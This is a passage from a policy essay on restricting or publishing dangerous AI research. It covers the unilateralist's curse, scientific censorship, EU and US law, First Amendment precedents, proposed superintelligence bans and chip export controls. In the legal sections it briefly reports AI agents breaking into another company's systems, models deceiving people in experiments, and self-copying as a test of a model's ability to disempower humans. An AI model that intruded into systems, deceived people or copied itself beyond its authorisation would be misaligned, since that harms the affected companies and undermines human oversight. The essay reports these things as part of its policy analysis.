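| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only replacing the whole lock system | Slowly and expensively, one building at a time |
| How to enrich uranium, if published in the 1960s | No adequate defence against the bomb | Shelters give some protection, but designs for centrifuges do not help anyone build them |
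| How to imitate a person's voice | Partly: software may detect some fakes | With difficulty, because people rely on voices |

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI often exploits weaknesses that, unlike software flaws, programmers cannot patch. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's useful habit of recognising each other by voice. AI can imitate people wherever they deal with each other at a distance, so defending against it often means changing social habits.

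Automatic detection of fakes has limits. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help others learn to detect fake news. When they removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many new examples. A system for detecting fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag real people.

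The likely defenders also include companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could have discovered the method themselves, so publication helps them less than it helps a poorly equipped attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

Their analysis considers only security, and mainly deliberate misuse. They left out the economic and scientific benefits of publishing, and noted that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing. A paper that makes misuse slightly easier may therefore still be worth publishing. Most of their AI examples involve fake text and voices. An AI method for finding software flaws would fit the older pattern better, because defenders can still respond with patches, provided they can install them as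 fast as attackers find flaws.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten scientists each know a result that would be dangerous to publish. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each acts on their own judgment, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

where p is each scientist's chance of error and N is the number of scientists. With 20 scientists it is 88%. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, named the problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the prize is worth. When anyone can publish, the decision belongs in effect to whoever is most optimistic. To bring the group's risk back down to 10%, each scientist would need an error rate of about 1%.

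The 65% figure holds only if the errors are independent. If all ten read the same evidence and would make the same mistake, the chance stays at 10%. Real cases probably fall in between, since scientists in one field share much of their training but differ in temperament.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed several remedies. The scientists could pool their evidence and try to agree. A scientist who cannot consult the others could consider what it would imply if nobody else favoured publishing, and publish only if the case still looked strong. The scientists could also all accept the decision of the group or of one member. Nobody would accept a rule that the tallest scientist decides, but even that would bring the risk back to 10%.

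The same arithmetic counts against censorship when any one person can block a paper. If ten reviewers each have a veto, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe paper dangerous, they will block 65% of safe papers. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote would block a safe paper, or approve a dangerous one, only about once in 7,000 cases. The calculation supports group decisions, and it counts equally against giving many officials a veto and letting every scientist decide alone whether to publish.

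An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. One explanation is that groups often have a shared reason to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues' model assumes that everyone wants the common good, but a ministry or company may want to hide a danger that embarrasses it, and then the person who publishes alone may be the only one judging fairly. When the staff of *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and printed it, they similarly believed that nuclear secrecy let a small elite make policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether the staff had been wrong.

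### Scientists who censor each other

Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) argued in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* that scientists do a lot of the censoring themselves, often to protect somebody, though popular accounts usually blame governments and churches. They noted that even Galileo was persecuted mainly because rival professors appealed to the Church to punish him.

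Clark and colleagues define censorship as any action meant to keep a scientific idea from an audience for reasons other than poor quality. It is "hard" when an authority such as a university or a journal blocks the idea, and "soft" when people threaten somebody's career or reputation. Besides wanting to protect the public, censors may want to protect their own reputation, look virtuous, punish the author or spare a colleague trouble. For example, *Reply to Darlow and Gray* (Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the economist Roland Fryer, who found no racial differences in police shootings, said colleagues had advised him not to publish because it would ruin his career.

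In a national survey of American academics that Clark and colleagues cite, 34% said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. A quarter said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. The free-speech group FIRE, which employs some of Clark's co-authors, counted 486 scholars who faced public campaigns over their teaching or research between 2000 and June 2023. In 64 of these cases, other scholars objected to the person's research, nearly always because they thought it harmful. The full count averages about 20 cases a year in a country with more than a million academics, but it leaves out private warnings like the one Fryer described.

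Censorship is hard to measure because almost every paper has faults that a hostile reviewer can use to justify rejecting it. One experiment addressed this problem by sending ethics boards research proposals that differed only in which victims of discrimination they would study. The boards more often rejected the proposals about discrimination against white men. They gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, that applied equally to the proposals they accepted.

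Darlow and Gray objected that one of the surveys, from New Zealand, had a very low response rate, and Clark and colleagues agreed that its figures might be too high or too low. Darlow and Gray also thought that some restraint was justified, and that less would be needed if the communities under study took part in the research. Clark and colleagues replied that nobody had measured the benefits and drawbacks of either approach.

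Most of this evidence concerns findings about race and sex, so it shows little about how scientists treat results that could help someone build a weapon. Clark and colleagues mainly object to journals rejecting sound papers over vague harms to a group's dignity. They accept that it may be reasonable to consider harm before publishing work that raises the risk of a pandemic or a nuclear war. They propose sending journals versions of the same study with opposite results, and checking whether the harms that censors predict happen. The second test would also be useful for dangerous technology, but it would work poorly for disasters that can happen only once.

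### Governments, journals and individual scientists

Mill's argument is strongest against governments, because a government can silence an author throughout the country. The objections about clumsy laws and concentrated power also apply mainly to the state. But elected legislators, unlike editors and scientists, can represent the strangers who would bear the risk. A law can also bind the one scientist in ten who misjudges the danger, at least within the country's borders.

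An editor has much less power, as long as other journals make their own decisions. If they all adopt the same policy, an author has nowhere else to publish and Mill's objection applies again. In 2003, after the mousepox study and another in which scientists built a poliovirus from chemicals, a group of leading journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information. Two years later a US health official asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to print a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply. The journal delayed the paper but then published it because the academy's leaders judged that the information was already available and would help people protect the milk.

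Editors have milder options than refusing a paper. In 2007 an American biosecurity board suggested adding context, removing sensitive details, delaying publication or sending the full paper only to readers who need it. These options work better against data hazards than idea hazards. Authors can now post papers online without a journal, so an editor's refusal protects the public less than it once did and does less to silence the author.

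Scientists who withhold their own work coerce nobody, so the arguments against giving a censor power over others do not apply to them. Their silence can still deprive others of results they could use to defend against the danger. Self-interest can also distort their judgment, since publishing brings credit and grants, while fear for their reputation may lead them to hide harmless results. They also cannot stop others from publishing. Szilard withheld his reactor paper in 1940, but a year earlier he had been unable to make Joliot withhold his work.

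## What does the law forbid now, and what could it forbid?

Neither the European Union nor the United States forbids private researchers to look for better ways of building AI. Their laws mostly regulate products, exports and government secrets, and exempt a great deal of research. Congress could go much further. A rule against releasing dangerous models would have a fairly good chance of surviving a court challenge, but a rule against publishing ideas would have a poor chance.

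### European law mostly starts at the market

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two exemptions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and used only for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. A university can therefore train a model to study how models deceive people, and a company can experiment on its next product, without meeting the Act's requirements. The second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as trying out a hiring program on actual applicants.

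Even the Act's bans follow this pattern. It forbids companies to sell or use a system that scores citizens on their social behaviour if the score leads to bad treatment in unrelated settings, but computer scientists may still study how such a system would work.

The Act is less clear about the largest models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, which can be well before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or prototyping before it markets them. A developer that keeps a powerful model in-house to speed up its own research may therefore escape most of the Act. The Act also exempts systems that serve only military or national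 security purposes.

### What Americans may not share

A US president can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The order that governs classification also protects basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. Officials can therefore make a military contractor's AI results secret, but they cannot simply classify a discovery that a private laboratory made with its own money. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which is "born secret" even when it is produced privately, and Congress has passed no similar law for AI. Under a 1951 law, the patent office can still order private inventors to keep their inventions secret, and more than 5,000 such orders are in force. A company can avoid that risk by not applying for a patent.

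Under export law, the Commerce Department treats sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A company in California that shows a Chinese engineer on a work visa how to make certain advanced chips may need the same licence as if it had sent the instructions to China. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

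Most university research falls outside these rules because of an exclusion for fundamental research. To qualify, the work must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and the researchers must not have accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A separate exclusion covers information that is already public. The policy goes back to 1985, when President Ronald Reagan issued a directive that the government should control federally funded basic research only by classifying it.

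Under these exclusions, a professor who intends to publish a training method can explain it to foreign students, but a company that keeps the same method secret cannot rely on the exclusion for fundamental research. Even then, the company needs a licence only if the government controls that technology, and it controls few AI methods. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added to its control list the unpublished parameters of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Four months later, under a new president, it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The much larger system of chip export controls restricts equipment rather than knowledge.

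### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's main order on powerful AI models relies on developers' cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

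According to The Washington Times (2026), the order also prohibits any interpretation that would turn the voluntary scheme into a licensing or clearance requirement. That is correct about the scheme, but it could easily be mistaken for a general ban on licensing. The relevant clause states only that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Agencies keep any powers they have under other laws, Congress can still create a licence, and a later president could revoke the whole order.

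But agencies have very little such power at present. Mark and Scher reviewed the likely sources of it in a study of American law published nine months before the order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes technical standards but cannot enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden invoked in his own order on AI, lets presidents secure supplies for national defence, and using it to keep a product off the market would require a very broad reading of the law. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of major economic or political importance. The Court used the doctrine in 2022 to strike down a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. Licensing AI models would surely count as a major question, so it would require a new law.

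### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which would forbid anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

News reports disagree about when the two men introduced the bill. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives 3 September, but the announcement from Sanders's office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming". On 16 September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills that nobody had formally introduced. The sponsors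 unveiled the bill on 23 September, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that it did not yet have a number.

The definition of superintelligence became much narrower between Sanders and Casar's first summary and the introduction of their bill. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The release that accompanied the bill, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. A program that did most office tasks about as well as a competent employee would arguably have met the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover any system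 capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

The pause uses a more measurable test, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes that many. GPT-4 probably exceeded the threshold in 2023, so the pause would affect every leading AI company. A bipartisan U.S. Senate bill from the previous year, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to CongressDocket, an unofficial guide to legislation, the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the pause's threshold.

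Once the new department's rules were in place, a company would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Casar added the ability to develop new AI in place of humans, which many AI companies are openly trying to achieve.

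Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty". A court would dissolve the company and cancel its charter, according to MeriTalk.

Neither the sponsors' summary nor their release mentions a ban on publishing research. Under the bill as they describe it, a mathematician could still publish a better training method, and a university could test it on small models. But the bill would restrict research that needs a very large training run, and putting an advanced model's parameters online would count as deployment. The hardest case is a scientist who publishes a method that others use to build a forbidden system. A prosecutor might call this an attempt to circumvent the ban, but would then have to contend with the constitutional protection of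 speech.

The bill has little chance of passing soon. The Los Angeles Times gave it long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, and neither chamber had voted on it by early October 2026. The House had planned to leave after the week of 14 September and return only after the elections of 3 November. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants more regulation, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred a more measured approach.

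According to WLRN, members of both parties introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development, but only if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

### Bernstein, Junger and *The Progressive*

American courts have never ruled on a ban on AI research, so lawyers argue from three cases about encryption and the hydrogen bomb. All three concern prior restraint, a legal bar on speech before publication rather than punishment afterwards. Since *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931, the Supreme Court has treated prior restraints as almost always unconstitutional under the First Amendment.

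In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it online. He sued in 1995, and a federal trial judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. She then ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

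In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed with her, two to one. Officials could refuse a licence almost at will and had no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The panel emphasised that its decision was narrow, covering source code that cryptographers use to exchange ideas. It did not hold that all software is speech.

This decision has no legal force, though campaigners still quote it as if it settled the matter. In September 1999 the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, so the rehearing never took place, and a trial judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it, but they omit the more important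 fact that the appeals court had already withdrawn the ruling.

*Junger v. Daley* is the better precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that he could export a printed chapter containing a program, but needed a licence to put the same program online. The trial judge sided with the government because he thought source code is mainly functional and only rarely expresses an idea.

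In 2000 the federal appeals court that covers Ohio reversed the trial judge. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share ideas, but added that judges weighing the government's reasons for regulating a program should also consider what the program can do. It sent the case back to be reconsidered under the relaxed rules and never decided whether the old licensing system was constitutional. *Junger* therefore allows a researcher to bring a free-speech claim over code but doesn't guarantee that the claim will succeed.

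The third case is the only one in which a judge stopped a publication because of the born-secret rule. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court to stop the magazine.

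Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. In March he forbade *The Progressive* to print it. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage free speech, while wrongly letting it publish might open the way to nuclear war. That September a newspaper printed a letter with much the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court reviewed Warren's order.

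The case is a weak precedent for AI. Warren could rely on a federal law that specifically covered nuclear weapon designs, and everybody knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. His order also held back the information for only about six months, because other people worked it out too.

### Would American courts allow a licence or a secrecy rule?

Mark and Scher applied these cases to two possible laws. The first would require a developer to get approval before training a powerful model, publishing its parameters or selling access to it. The second would let the government classify AI research, as it classifies nuclear weapon designs. They expected the first to survive in court if Congress drafted it carefully, and the second to face great difficulty.

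If the government classified a paper and tried to enforce the classification, that would be a traditional prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court let the *New York Times* print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judges have since used a test from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in that case, which is whether publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The government could point to real explosions when it argued about the hydrogen bomb. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allowed a prior restraint because of a speculative danger, even human extinction.

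A government lawyer would now certainly cite the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026. But a break-in at one company is far from irreparable damage to the nation, and a judge would also ask how suppressing a particular paper would prevent another break-in. Classification would probably have the best chance against detailed instructions for something that could kill a great many people, and almost none against general work on making training more efficient.

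Mark and Scher's case for licensing depends on the difference between a model's algorithms and its parameters. The First Amendment probably protects the code for training a model, because engineers read, teach and discuss it. But the trained parameters are billions of numbers that mainly instruct a machine. They compare an AI model to a skyscraper, which may express an architect's ideas, but the city still regulates its lift shafts and fire exits.

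This distinction is reasonable, but courts might not draw it so neatly. Some scientists use published parameters as research material to find out how models work. On the other hand, judges have restricted even readable code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court considered an order forbidding the publisher of a hacker magazine to post a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that the code was partly speech but upheld the order because it was directed at what the program did. A rule against releasing a model that can attack computer networks could be defended with the same argument.

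If a court decides that a licence restricts speech, it will first ask whether the restriction depends on content. A rule that limits all models above a certain size is probably content-neutral, so it would have to be substantially related to an important public interest, which is a fairly easy test. A rule against models that will explain how to make a bioweapon looks more like a rule about content, and the government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly written restriction. Mark and Scher think a rule could pass even this test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States.

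A licensing requirement is also legally safer than a flat ban because developers can obtain a licence. When officials decide in advance who may speak, the courts have required them to follow clear standards, decide quickly, justify any refusal, and allow an appeal to a judge. The export rules in Bernstein's case failed these tests, but a new AI law could meet them.

The Sanders–Casar pause might be harder to defend in court than the approval system that would follow it, because no company could get permission until the department had opened and written its rules. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for a first White House review, 30 to 60 days for public comments and up to 90 days for a final review. That adds up to as many as 240 days, not counting the time officials need to draft the rules and answer the comments, and complicated rules can stay open for comment for 180 days. If Congress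 required a licence without a pause, companies might release several new models before the rules were ready. With the pause, every delay would extend the ban and strengthen the companies' complaint. Congress could shorten the delay by exempting the new department from some of these steps and setting a deadline.

Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium would come dangerously close to a traditional prior restraint, but only if the First Amendment protects the activity. The government would reply that running thousands of chips for three months is conduct, like operating a chemical plant. This argument is strong because the Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to carry out experiments. It would be weaker against a university that trained a model in order to publish what it learned, because courts have long given special respect to academic freedom.

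These are predictions about cases that nobody has brought. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's page for the study, Mark (2025) calls the analysis a starting point and notes that the subject lies outside the supervising team's expertise. The institute wants governments to halt dangerous AI development. The study's doubts about classification are more persuasive than its confidence about licensing because the doubts go against what the two men would like to be true.

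### Scientific freedom in Europe and international law

The First Amendment protects scientists mainly when they speak or publish. European law also explicitly protects research. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research shall be free of constraint. Germany's constitution declares science, research and teaching free, and German courts apply this freedom to the choice of question and method as well as to publication. A German laboratory that lost the right to run an experiment would therefore have a clearer constitutional complaint than an American one.

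But European courts balance this freedom against other rights. Under the Charter, a limit must have a basis in law, leave the core of the freedom intact, and be proportionate to a legitimate aim. German judges allow restrictions that protect other constitutional values, such as life and health. Since 1991 German scientists have risked up to three years in prison for creating a human embryo for research. In 2010 Germany's constitutional court also upheld strict rules on genetically modified plants that applied to researchers as well as farmers. It held that legislators could act before scientists had settled how dangerous the plants were.

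That reasoning would help a government justify restricting AI on incomplete evidence, but the government would still have to show why a milder rule was not enough. A ban on training very large models without permission could probably pass this test if the danger was credible, but a ban on studying machine learning would not.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, contains no separate right to do research. Its court protects scientists through freedom of expression, which a state may limit where necessary for national security or public safety. The court does not presume that every prior restraint is illegal, although it examines them very carefully. European governments therefore have somewhat more room than the US government to stop a dangerous publication.

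The UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights obliges states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". It allows limits that are set out in law, fit the nature of the right and promote the general welfare. It also gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, so opponents of a research ban could cite it on behalf of patients as well as scientists. More than 170 states have joined, but the United States, which signed in 1977, has never ratified it. No international court can strike down a national law for violating the covenant, so it is more useful for criticising governments than for winning a researcher's case.

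### The problem with banning an outcome

A law against superintelligence has to describe something that does not exist. Legislators could ban an outcome, such as a machine that exceeds human ability; an input, such as training above a certain number of operations; or a list of particular dangerous abilities. The Sanders–Casar bill uses all three methods, which is sensible because each has a serious fault.

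The ban on an outcome fits the danger best but gives developers the least warning. They learn much of what a model can do only after training it, and users often find new abilities later by giving it better tools or instructions. A company might therefore commit the crime before it could know it had. Under the US Constitution, judges can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand what it forbids. Congress could limit the worst penalties to people who intended to build a superintelligence or ignored an obvious risk that they would. But this would give a careless company a reason not to investigate what its model can do.

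The words "most domains" are hard to apply because the answer depends on how domains are counted. Suppose a system outperforms people in five domains out of ten, including mathematics. If an official splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, the same system outperforms people in seven domains out of twelve and becomes illegal. The law also has to specify whether "human performance" means that of an average adult, a professional or the best expert in the world. Today's models are far better than most people at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, so these choices would greatly affect which systems the law forbids.

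Nobody can directly test the other part of the definition, the ability to disempower humanity, without risking that outcome. Regulators would have to rely on substitutes, such as whether a model copies itself to another computer during a controlled test, and then argue about how much the results prove.

The list of precursor abilities is meant to solve this by drawing the line earlier, but it may draw it much too early. Existing models have deceived people in experiments, and any program that plays poker well has to bluff. A ban on systems able to deceive people, if read literally, would outlaw much of today's AI. If officials read it more narrowly, the rule would depend on their judgment rather than the text. The state cloning bills that seemed to outlaw identical twins had a similar fault, because their drafters described a feature that harmless things also have.

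A limit on operations avoids most of these arguments, because a company can calculate the number before training starts and an official can check it afterwards. But the number measures the size of a training run, not its danger, and better methods keep increasing what a developer can do below the limit. The 2025 Senate bill would let the secretary of energy propose a new definition, which Congress would have to approve. This would keep the law more up to date than a fixed number would, if Congress acted quickly.

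The best law would probably use the number only to decide who needs a permit, and have regulators judge the danger during the permit process. Developers would know beforehand whether to apply. Regulators could then ask for tests during training and stop the run if a dangerous ability appeared. They would still have a good deal of discretion, but a company could challenge a refusal in court before anyone faced prison.

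### Can companies forbid rival research by contract?

AI companies already try to restrict some AI development through their terms of use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all forbidden customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models. Otherwise, a rival could ask a leading model millions of questions and train a cheaper one on the answers, a method called distillation. Meta's early Llama licences contained a similar rule, even though anyone could download the models.

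Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that courts may well refuse to enforce the terms AI companies set on the use of their models. A licence normally permits a use that the owner could otherwise forbid. But American copyright protects human authorship, and a model's answers usually have no human author. Its parameters may not qualify either, because an automatic process produces them. The company may therefore own nothing that it could license.

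An AI company could still sue a customer for breach of contract. But federal copyright law overrides some state contract claims, particularly those that would create something like copyright where Congress has provided none. Henderson and Lemley thought that bans on competition would be even harder to enforce in court than bans on harmful uses. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a customer posts a model's answers online and a stranger trains on them, the company can't sue the stranger for breach of contract.

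When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce these terms. Companies had suspended some accounts, but a determined rival can open new ones. Henderson and Lemley were not much troubled by the weak enforcement, because the same terms can deter honest researchers from testing models for faults. They wanted legislators, not companies, to decide which uses of AI to forbid. The rules against rival models do nothing for safety, since they apply equally to careful and reckless competitors and leave the company that wrote them free to build whatever it likes.

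## Can limits on chips and models hold back research?

Limits on chips can hold back the largest AI systems for some years, but they restrain ideas much less. A government can find and count advanced chips, and American export controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to train leading models. But researchers developed many of the methods in today's models on fairly small computers, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. No country has yet limited chips in order to slow research everywhere, so the evidence comes from China and from past discoveries.

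### Four ways to control chips and models

A few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Most of the chips end up in relatively few large data centres. Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore treated computing power as the main point of control in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025).

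The simplest control is an export limit, which works only while the barred buyers cannot make, smuggle or rent equally good chips.

A training threshold, such as the Sanders–Casar bill's 10²⁵ operations, limits the size of a single training run. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40% of full speed for 30 days:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations

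An inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can work out the company's largest possible training run without reading its code.

Chip tracking lets a government know where chips are. In one proposed method, a server at a known place sends a chip a coded message, and the chip replies. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

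The fourth control applies to finished models. A company can keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own servers and let customers use the model only by sending it questions. Outsiders then cannot copy the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis listed 35 measures and graded how ready the technology for each was. A grade of "low" means that no working prototype existed. The grades don't account for politics, so a measure can be technically easy and still have no chance of becoming law.

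| Measure | Technical readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspect data centres regularly | High |
| Set a limit on training operations | High |
| Limit the open release of models | High |
| Protect weights from theft | Medium |
| Build location checks into chips | Low |
| Build monitoring of a chip's use into the chip | Low |
| Make models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses | Low |

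Location checks have advanced since then. In 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, introduced Fleet Intelligence, a system that lets customers verify where their chips are. Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026) reports that the company will require foreign cloud providers to use it, and that the system already covers more than 100,000 chips.

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks mandatory. In March 2026 the semiconductor industry's association called the bill's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the demands, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the assurance.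 Even if the checks are feasible, they will not catch smugglers who can switch them off.

### What export controls have done to Chinese AI

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In 2023 it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through foreign affiliates. Many of them then rented American chips in data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia, and others bought smuggled ones.

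Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022.) Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Court documents and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

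The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smuggled chips made up a fifth of China's supply and rented foreign chips nearly a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If that is right, more than 40% of the computing power available to Chinese companies came through gaps in the controls.

American policy also changed direction in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began considering some sales of advanced chips to China case by case. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, limited shipments of a product to half the quantity its maker sold for use in the United States. China in effect blocked Nvidia's H200, one of the chips the United States had approved, to encourage its companies to use domestic chips.

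Even with the gaps, Chinese companies had far fewer chips than American ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the country's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a supporter of the controls cited an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.9 million B300s, a newer and much more powerful chip, in 2026 alone. Huawei, China's main producer, would make 1–2% as much computing capacity. Yet the best Chinese models were only about six months behind the best American ones.

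Under a US rule of 19 November 2026, data centres anywhere in the world need an American licence to give Chinese companies remote use of computing power above a set limit, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. Companies already selling more than this have about three months to get a licence. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s could perform almost 10²⁵ operations in a year. The limit therefore allows a good deal of research but is much too low for a company that needs a leading model within months.

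The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. The bureau had also supported a bill that would let it regulate this, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to do so.

Chinese companies expect delays. Tencent's president said training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, reports that a new model from Zhipu, due in November, was late and might not be released until 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot, another developer, said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power. These are forecasts from the first weeks of the rule, and some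 come from unnamed people. American companies were also cracking down on distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any delay.

The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. The bank UBS expects domestic makers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Even at that share, they might not make enough to meet demand. DeepSeek has been training its next main model on Huawei chips, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* in the Hindustan Times. If it succeeds, American controls will be much less effective, though Huawei's best chips still trail Nvidia's.

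Evidence from China is mixed on whether chip limits hold back research. Mint's *America’s chip restrictions are biting in China* reported that DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 because it lacked chips. But shortages also changed what researchers worked on. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that limited computing power was one reason Chinese companies concentrated on efficiency.

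Chinese developers could also learn from American papers and models. A worldwide limit would leave nobody ahead to copy from, so it might slow research more than the six-month gap suggests.

### How fast do better methods weaken a limit?

How quickly a fixed limit on training weakens depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If methods improve threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take

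10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³

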